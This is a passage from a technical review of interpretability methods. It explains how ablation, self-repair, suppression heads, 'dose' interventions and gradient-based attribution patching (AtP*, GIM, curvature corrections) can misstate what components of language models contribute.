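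In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads tested changed the lead by more than 0.12 nats when removed alone. Removing 24 brakes together raised the lead by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Testing heads one at a time would have missed nearly all of this effect.

These results are compatible with Oskin's if most opposing contributions are upkeep and a small part is suppression. The small part would barely affect medians over ordinary text but is easy to see in a task with two competing labels. The disagreement is then about how large that part is and how often it changes the answer.

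### A test that would separate them

To settle this, an experiment would have to remove only the opposition that depends on which candidate is wrong. It could work as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in which of two candidates is wrong, such as which of two names occurs twice.
2. Subtract from each component's output its average and whatever a fixed map of the layer's input predicts. Using some of the pairs, select the components whose remaining output opposes whichever candidate is wrong.
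3. On new pairs, replace this remaining output in all the selected components at once with its value from the other prompt.
4. Make changes of the same size to random components in the same layers.

If the opposition is upkeep, the replacement should affect the choice between the candidates no more than the random changes do. The wrong candidate's logit should rise relative to the right one's if the opposition is computation, while the logits of unrelated tokens stay about the same. Subtracting the fixed map makes the test strict, because it also removes any suppression that works the same way on every input.

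Gao and Gao's experiment comes close to this. They removed the brakes as a group, used new prompts and compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which preserved the constant part but removed everything else, and that may have included upkeep that varies with the text. Oskin separated out the constant part and tested ordinary text, but removed only eight small components at a time.

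## From 2023: Why removing a component understates what it did

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the right name's lead over the wrong one barely shrank, because later heads compensated. Because of this self-repair, ablation can make a head that adds 3 to a logit look as if it added 1.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. Removing a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose information they would have used. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than that.

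Removing attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. The later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less once layer 18 no longer raised it.

To measure the whole reaction, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For the middle layers, the reaction made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. The reaction was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the reaction. Almost all of the reaction there came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less, and hardly any came from backup.

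Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, but this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favour models that can do without them.

They also give a small example that shows why removal alone can't separate the two reactions. One component writes x, which is normally equal to u, and a later component writes f(x). The later component could be an eraser or a backup:

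eraser: f(x) = −x

backup: f(x) = 0 if x = u, and f(x) = u otherwise

If an experimenter sets x to 0, the eraser's output rises from −u to 0 and the backup's rises from 0 to u. Both rise by u, and the total x + f(x) doesn't change in either case. Setting x to half its normal value does distinguish them, because the eraser then writes −u/2 while the backup already writes u.

### When there is nothing left to suppress

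Because of copy suppression, removing a component can understate what it contributed. Suppose the name movers add 4 to Mary's logit, and head 10.7 responds to that prediction by subtracting 1.5. Removing the name movers also ends the suppression, so Mary's logit falls by only 2.5 instead of 4.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair on the naming task works this way. They removed the name movers and compared every later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after:

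share(c) = [after(c) − before(c)] / sum over later components i of [after(i) − before(i)]

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 percent. The denominator is a net total, so any component that made the loss worse would inflate the other components' shares.

Much of the rest came from backup heads, which react to the name movers in the opposite way.

| | Reaction when the name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name |
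|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both reactions, and both reversals raise Mary's logit. But unlike the negative heads, most backup heads hardly respond to the part of the name movers' output that lies along Mary's unembedding vector. Something else in the output must hold them back, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

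Suppressors also compensate for one another. When head 10.7 suppresses a token, head 11.10 has less left to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. This interaction accounts for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. Ablation can therefore understate the effect of a component that lowers the answer as well as one that raises it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The naming and factual prompts are narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens and models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined self-repair as the part of the result that the head's own contribution doesn't explain:

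self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent of tokens on which each head contributed most. For many heads in the later layers, later components compensated for the head's removal, though on average incompletely. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the right token's logit rose when the head was removed. For some heads, including 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the size of the contribution was almost no help in predicting the effect of removal. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

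One of the mechanisms they found involves no component at all. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP layers run side by side, so nothing comes after a head in the last layer except the final normalisation. Some of these heads showed self-repair anyway. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, since heads that contribute strongly tend to write in directions the stream already points in, and the normalisation scale shrinks with it. If the scale falls from s to s′, every remaining contribution grows:

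change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the head contributed 0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the 0.29 difference is self-repair caused by the 2 percent change in scale.

The usual figure for the share of self-repair due to normalisation is 30 percent, but this is a rough estimate. Rushing and Nanda divided the normalisation effect on each token by the head's direct effect rather than by the total self-repair. Before averaging, they set values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 percent to 100, because the averages were otherwise too extreme to interpret. They say the figure could also mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole contribution in about 30 percent of cases.

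They also traced the MLP reaction to individual neurons. They removed head 10.11, which sits just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired most. On many of them, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been suppressing the correct token and now suppressed it less, although the layer as a whole was raising that token. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When they removed a head in Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases.

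Different neurons helped on different prompts. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens. Besides the few strong neurons, about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

### Heads that respond to unfinished work

Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis called iterative inference to explain why backup heads exist. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also marks it as done. If that head is missing, the job is not marked as done, so the next capable head would do it.

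Backup name movers fit this description. They copy names on some ordinary text even when every other head is intact. When Rushing and Nanda fed them the stream that the name movers normally read, they began copying names on the naming task too.

Other heads respond to their own output. When the researchers added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head's contribution fell in proportion to how much they added. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, and circuits like the one for the naming task depend on particular heads in a particular order. Iterative inference may therefore describe only some of what a model does.

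### Opposition between neighbouring layers

A head that reacts in proportion to its input is more like the eraser than the backup. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found proportional opposition between whole layers of intact models. They measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers write, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The average was about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. If both layers write vectors of equal length, each layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote.

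To test whether the later layer was reacting to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scaling. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially in the early part of the model. In an ablation, this would look like self-repair, although it lies on the same curve as the opposition in the intact model. They caution that the response to removal may have a separate cause, since a model never receives such inputs in normal use.

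The opposition is selective. Of the directions in which a layer writes most, the next layer reversed some completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layers remove the wrong ones, but did not test this.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern between neighbouring layers. Since self-repair is well documented in GPT-2, this kind of correction can't be the only source of self-repair.

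### A scale for interventions

The experiments with single components mostly compared two states, intact and removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures the states in between and argues that most of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model.

They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They then measured the margin, the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones.

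In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for a large part of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

The dose measures how much of the core's normal signal remains. If the core's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, and m is halfway between them, the dose sets the activation to

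activation = m − ½ × dose × (a′ − a)

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6, so the model is intact. A dose of +½ lowers it to 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, which reverses the signal.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of later components they call directions, which are single neurons, single channels of attention heads, or patterns taken from a weight matrix. Each direction writes one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. To measure a direction's contribution E, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core gets the mirrored dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative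 if it opposes it.

The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

At dose 0, the core is the same on both statements, so the own term reflects what the direction contributes through other routes. The gain measures how the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

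### Why a negative gain is not a reserve

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, which promotes the word "false", has an own term of −0.393 and a gain of −0.398. The law gives

intact: −0.393 + (−0.398 × 1) = −0.791

neutral: −0.393 + (−0.398 × 0) = −0.393

reversed: −0.393 + (−0.398 × −1) = +0.005

The neuron opposes the verdict by 0.791 in the intact model and by 0.393 when the core becomes neutral. An ablation study would count this 0.398 rise in its contribution as self-repair, even though the neuron still opposes the verdict.

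A reserve's contribution would stay flat while the core was working and rise only after much of the core's signal had gone. A counterweight's contribution changes with every change in the core, including small ones. If the core's signal reverses and pushes towards the wrong verdict, the counterweight pushes back towards the right one.

The table shows the same calculation for the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues feature from each model. The measured values are averages over true and false statements.

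| Model | Own | Gain | Intact, measured | Intact, from the law | Neutral, from the law | Reversed, from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.195 | −0.653 | −1.07 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.87 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |

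The line misses Gemma's intact value by about a fifth, partly because the neuron opposes true verdicts twice as strongly as false ones. Ahmad and colleagues therefore prefer a better-fitting version with a shared gain and a separate own term for each kind of statement. With Gemma's core reversed, this neuron alone restored 17 percent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 percent on false ones.

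### How well the line holds

Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it on new measurements at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is nearly gone. It doesn't establish that the response is exactly straight, since joining the neighbouring measurements gave a quarter of the line's misfit and a quadratic curve gave a sixth. Any smooth response looks roughly straight over a short range, so the sign of the gain is more informative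 than the shape. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off and the law fails for most directions.

They also checked whether normalisation could explain the result. In the three neurons they audited, it accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change, and rescaling can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because they removed outputs, which shrank the stream, whereas replacing the core's activation with another natural value doesn't necessarily shrink it.

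The weights alone partly indicate which directions will respond. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the vector the core writes tend to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment doesn't indicate the gain's sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the gain.

### The law in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the law to the naming task, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and tested the circuit's ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative gains. Head 10.7 had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. The other six were name mover 10.0 and five of the backup heads.

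A head with a negative gain can still support Mary on balance if its own term is positive, so the seven heads need not all lower her. A backup head's negative gain means that the name movers already hold it back in the intact model, while head 10.7's means that the name movers' prediction gives it something to suppress. The law describes both cases with one number, but the heads work through the opposite attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues found.

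Of the three exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded to the core. Head 11.10 responded, but nonlinearly. The core affected it largely through head 10.7, which also changed with the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly linear and its gain almost quadrupled. The test also depended on the intact measurements. Without them, two of the seven heads no longer passed, and one head that comes before the core, and so can't react to it, began to pass.

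### What the dose study leaves open

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a gain that exists before any ablation. Their evidence is strong for the directions they measured, but it covers only two tasks, each with two opposing answers.

The way they chose the directions limits what the counts can show. For the true-or-false task, they searched the weights for directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They fixed the list before measuring any doses, which protects against picking the directions that happened to respond. But because they selected directions by their words, 68 out of 81 does not estimate how common such gains are in a model, and they say the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to this selection. In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions had suitable words, and they fitted lines to 16.

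They also did not add up the counterweights' contributions to find their share of the total self-repair. They state that their results do not rule out true reserves elsewhere, meaning components that are inactive in the intact model and start working only after an ablation. The backup heads they tested in GPT-2 small were not reserves of this kind, but those heads come from only one circuit.

Their account offers an explanation for the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If each random replacement delivers a different dose, a component with a fixed gain will react by a different amount each time. This is plausible, but ordinary text has no matched partner from which to calculate a dose, so nobody has tested it there.

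### How the replacement value changes the ranking

The dose scale also shows why zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree about the same component. If an ablation sets the core's activation to v, the dose it delivers is

dose = 2 × (m − v) / (a′ − a)

For the neuron with activations of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, m is 4, so an activation of 0 is as far from neutral as one of 8. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which is twice as far from neutral as full reversal. On the false statement, a′ − a is +4 and the dose is +2, so zero ablation doubles the neuron's signal.

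Suppose neuron A has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, neuron B has 2 and −2, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "true" minus that of "false". The table shows how much this difference falls on a true statement when an experimenter replaces one neuron's activation, assuming later components don't react to the change.

| Replacement value | Loss for A | Loss for B | Larger loss |
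|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 2 | A |
| Mean over both kinds of statement | 1 | 2 | B |
| Value from a false statement | 2 | 4 | B |
| Value from another true statement | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Zero ablation ranks A first because it removes a constant of 5 that A writes on every statement, which doesn't help separate true from false. Mean ablation keeps the constant. Resampling, averaged over both kinds of donor, gives the same losses as mean ablation, 1 for A and 2 for B.

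That agreement depends on the simple arithmetic of the example. In a real model, later components react nonlinearly, and the two methods disturb them in different ways. Neuron B never takes its mean value of 0 on these statements, so mean ablation gives later layers an unusual input. Resampling gives them a value that does occur, but half the time it represents the wrong answer. In the dose study, resampled doses clustered near +1 and −1, so resampling would have left the signal nearly unchanged on some prompts and reversed it on others.

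Mean ablation was neutral on average but not on every prompt. When two partner statements give a neuron nearly the same activation, the denominator of the dose is tiny, so even a small shift produces a large dose. The largest dose in the study was 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave head 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for head 9.9. The method therefore tests these two heads under different conditions, although they do the same job in the circuit.

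The replacement value also affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation scale shrank, amplifying the remaining logits, on 91 percent of these tokens with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. They therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest keeping the normalisation scale fixed.

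For a suppressor, the choice of replacement values for the core can reverse the conclusion. The Gemma neuron in the earlier table opposes the right verdict by 0.20 when the core is neutral, but supports it by 0.46 when the core is reversed. A researcher would therefore classify the neuron as opposing the answer if they used the core's average value, and as a backup if they used values from the partner statement.

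### Choosing the least harmful value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose letting the model's performance determine the replacement. Their method searches for the single constant that gives the lowest average loss over all the prompts:

optimal value = the constant a that minimises the average loss when o(c) is replaced by a

The component's importance is the model's loss after a constant replaces the component's output, minus the loss of the intact model. An ordinary ablation can do two kinds of damage. It removes the information the component conveyed about the prompt, and it may also feed later components a misleading value. Only the loss of information should count toward the component's importance, so the best constant is the one that misleads later components least.

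Suppose a component outputs 10 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the model answers "yes" whenever the output exceeds 0.5. The component's mean output is 1, so mean ablation makes the model answer "yes" every time, which is wrong on 90 percent of prompts. Replacing the output with 0 makes it always answer "no", which is wrong on 10 percent. Losing the component therefore accounts for only 10 points of the error under mean ablation, and the other 80 come from the choice of constant. Zero happens to be optimal here. If the component's outputs and the threshold were both 5 higher, any constant up to 5.5 would be optimal, and the mean of 6 would still make the model wrong on 90 percent of prompts.

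On the same prompts, the optimal value never produces a higher loss than zero or mean ablation, since both also use a constant. It also never produces a higher loss than resampling from unrelated prompts, whose average loss is an average over many constants. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest estimate of importance among these methods, and it can change the ranking of components when the other methods' replacement values add more loss for some components than for others.

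Replacing a component with the best constant doesn't prevent self-repair. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the core's signal still disappears, backup heads still copy the name and counterweights still weaken. A component with good backups will therefore score close to zero. That score is correct as a measure of whether the model can manage without the component, but not of what the component did in the intact run. Suppressors could even get a negative importance when the loss measures performance on a narrow task. On the naming task, removing the negative heads together improves the model's preference for the right name, so replacing them with the best constants could leave the model better off than intact. Measuring what a component did in the intact run requires holding the later components fixed, as path patching does, or measuring their reactions at several doses.

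## From 2024: Gradients that vanish where effects cancel

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component at once. Two different errors can make the result misleading.

An estimation error is a difference between the estimated effect of patching a component and the actual effect. Masking occurs when self-repair or similar compensation hides part of what the component did, so even an exact measurement of the patching effect understates the component's contribution. A more accurate estimate of the patching effect therefore doesn't correct for masking.

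When a later head suppresses what an earlier head wrote, the direct and indirect effects of patching the earlier head partly cancel. The total effect then understates what the earlier head did, and because it is small, it is also hard to estimate.

### Opposing effects of one component

Suppose that patching a component changes the measure M by +3 through its direct path and by −2 through a later layer that responds to it. The real effect is 1. If the gradient gives the direct part correctly but puts the indirect part at −3, the estimate is 0, and the component ranks alongside those that do nothing. The 50 percent error in the indirect part makes the total wrong by 100 percent. A smaller error is enough when the effects cancel more closely. With effects of +30 and −29, overestimating the size of the negative effect by about 3 percent also gives 0.

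Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses some important components in this way. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer of the model, each time blocking a different layer. To block a layer, it sets the gradient that passes back through the layer's output to zero, as if that output stayed the same when earlier components changed. With L layers, the score is

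GradDrop(c) = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate(c) with that layer blocked|

Suppose the model in the example has twelve layers and the indirect effect runs entirely through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, so that estimate is 3. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0. Blocking any of the other ten layers also gives 0, because +3 and −3 still cancel. The score is therefore 3/11, or about 0.27. A component with a direct effect of 1 and no indirect effect would score 11/11, or 1.

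GradDrop doesn't recover the correct effect size in this example, but it ranks the component above those that have no effect, so researchers are more likely to patch it and measure its real effect. Like Kramár and colleagues' basic ranking, GradDrop's score doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and taking replacement values from a matching prompt about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 3 in the invented example, and the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Two of the three neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which is consistent with cancellation.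 The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes, which the ratio doesn't measure.

GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair of prompts often don't cancel on another. It also needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

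The method addresses estimation error. Kramár and colleagues suggest it may also reduce masking, since one of its terms blocks whichever layer compensates. In the example, that term equals the full direct effect of 3. But their experiments don't test whether the method reduces masking, because they scored every method by how well it found the components with the largest patching effects.

### Attention weights that barely respond

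Attribution patching also fails when the softmax in an attention head is nearly flat. If only one position's attention score changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the position's lead over the other positions combined. At d = 6 the weight is 0.9975. If patching the key at that position lowers d to −6, the weight falls to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is 12 × −0.0025, or −0.03, which misses 97 percent of the effect.

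Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model:

estimate = sum over positions of (new weight − old weight) × (gradient of M with respect to that weight)

Applying this fix to all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward runs. On the Barcelona prompt, it accounted for most of the improvement for the parts of attention heads. The fix and GradDrop together make up the AtP* method.

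This part of the method addresses only estimation error. Kramár and colleagues tested how quickly AtP* found the most important components, but not whether its estimates were the right size. To check for important components it had missed, they patched random groups of the remaining components and calculated an upper limit on the effect of any single remaining component.

### Attention that moves to a duplicate

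A gradient can also vanish because patching one attention score really does have no effect. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, trace this to the way softmax redistributes attention. Let q(j) be the attention score of position j, A(j) its attention weight after the softmax, and g(j) the rate at which the output logit changes with that weight. Raising q(j) increases the position's own weight and takes weight from every other position k:

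rate of change of A(j) = A(j) × (1 − A(j))

rate of change of A(k) = −A(k) × A(j)

To find the effect on the logit, multiply each rate by the corresponding g and add the results:

gradient for q(j) = g(j) × A(j) × (1 − A(j)) − sum over other positions k of g(k) × A(k) × A(j)

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − A(j) equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

gradient for q(j) = A(j) × sum over k of A(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

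The gradient therefore depends on differences between the positions' contributions to the logit. If all the positions that receive attention contribute equally, raising one score moves attention between them without changing the logit.

Take three positions with attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), and let the logit equal the head's output, so that g is also (1, 1, 0). The gradient for the first score is

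0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

The gradient for the second score is 0 for the same reason, and the third is 0 because its weight is 0. Yet the head's output of 1 comes entirely from the first two positions. Removing the first score moves all the attention to the second position and leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves it to the third and reduces the output to 0. (Softmax weights are never exactly 0, so in a real model the gradients would be tiny instead of zero.)

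The same formula also gives 0 for a nearly flat softmax, but patching then shows something different:

| Weights | Values | Gradient for first score | Change when first score is removed | Change when first two are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the zero is an estimation error that patching the score would reveal. In the second row, the gradient correctly predicts the result of patching, but both methods miss the score's importance. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly, which fixes only the first case.

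Edin and colleagues compare the second case to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so if we tested one soldier at a time, neither would appear responsible.

This kind of masking can hide suppression that works through attention. If a wrong candidate appears at two positions, a component that lowers a head's attention to one may only shift that attention to the other. The component's measured effect would then be close to zero, even if it is half of a mechanism that rules out the candidate.

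### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that leaves the forward pass as it is but changes how gradients flow back through the model.

GIM's first change flattens the softmax on the backward pass by dividing the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recalculating the weights. Suppose the scores are (4, 4, 0) and g is (1, 1, 0). The ordinary weights are about (0.495, 0.495, 0.009), and the gradient formula gives 0.0045 for each of the first two scores. The flattened weights are about (0.468, 0.468, 0.063), and the same formula gives 0.030. The exact derivative of a softmax with temperature 2 is half that, 0.015. Flattening gives more influence to the third position, whose different value in g keeps the first two gradients from being zero.

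Another change holds the normalisation scale constant, which leaves out the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to normalisation.

The remaining change corrects double counting. Suppose a query and a key both depend on the same input X, with query = 4X and key = 5X. At X = 3, they are 12 and 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to 0 reduces the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is

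3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360

GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities, which gives the correct answer here. But if a component affected only the query, the ordinary estimate of 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 would already be correct, and halving it would make it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that contribute more to one side than the other.

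The softmax and normalisation changes therefore address masking, while the halving addresses estimation error. Combining them makes the results harder to interpret. On a benchmark score for how well a circuit preserves the model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, against 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 1.56 for the best competing method tested on every task. GIM only roughly matched that method on a second score, for which Edin and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions. They suggest GIM may be better at separating positive from negative contributions, which would make it useful for finding suppressors.

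They also looked for the softmax effect directly. Among the most important attention weights, they counted cases where at least two positions received more than 1 percent of a head's attention and had nearly equal effects on the logit. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and the data. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The flattened gradient was closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient was.

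The effect is therefore common, but correcting for it may not be the main reason GIM works. Edin and colleagues removed each change separately and tested GIM on a related task, ranking the input tokens that a prediction depends on. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 3B, GIM scored 0.72 with or without the softmax change, but only 0.49 without the normalisation change and 0.47 without the halving. The softmax change helped more in some other tests, though its contribution was usually the smallest.

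A gradient should estimate the joint effect of two attention scores when an upstream change would alter both. If the change would alter only one, the ordinary gradient is right and GIM exaggerates the effect. Edin and colleagues say that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting scores.

### Curvature in the layers that follow

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied estimation error alone. They attribute most of it to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as a component moves from its original value to the replacement. Let f(t) be the measure M when the component has moved a fraction t of the way. Patching measures f(1) − f(0), while attribution patching uses only the slope at the start, f′(0). Zhang and Wang add a term for how fast the slope is changing:

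corrected estimate = f′(0) + ½ f″(0)

Suppose f(t) = 4t − 3t², where t goes from 0 to 1. The real effect is f(1) − f(0) = 1, but the slope at t = 0 is 4. The second derivative is −6, so the correction is half of that, −3, and the corrected estimate is exactly 1.

In a real model, the second derivatives form a huge table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every number in the component's output. The correction needs only the Hessian's product with one vector, the change in the component's output. One additional backward pass computes this product.

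The same term shows which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the correction with the original estimate:

reliability score = |½ f″(0)| / |f′(0)|

Despite the score's name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. In the example it is 3/4. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components and caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Even so, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation.

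A single correction can overshoot if the curvature changes quickly. If f(t) = 4t − 8t² + 5t³, the real effect is again 1 and the uncorrected estimate is 4, but the corrected estimate is −4, which is worse. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. Two steps give an estimate of −0.25, and five give 0.8. In general, the error falls with the square of the number of steps.

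They tested the correction on attention heads in fourteen combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. They calculated the path average separately for each head, using gradients from ten points between the two values.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Path average | GIM |
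|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, naming | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly | 71.4 |

A single correction reduced the error by 4 to 92 percent in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. The exception was the naming task in Pythia-410M, where the correction overshot. The gains were smallest on factual prompts, where large errors remained even after five steps.

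In theory, enough steps should eliminate the error. But for Pythia-410M on the naming task, a variant with about four times the computation still had an error of 17.6 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for five steps. So smooth curvature between the two values probably doesn't explain most of the remaining error.

The correction can change which heads researchers include in a circuit. Head 4.11, a previous-token head in GPT-2 small's naming circuit, had the seventh-largest patching effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

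### The objection to local fixes

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier methods fail because they correct for local curvature, the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. They argue that the correction should instead use the curvature of M's response after the signal has passed through every later layer. In three model families, this whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with local curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

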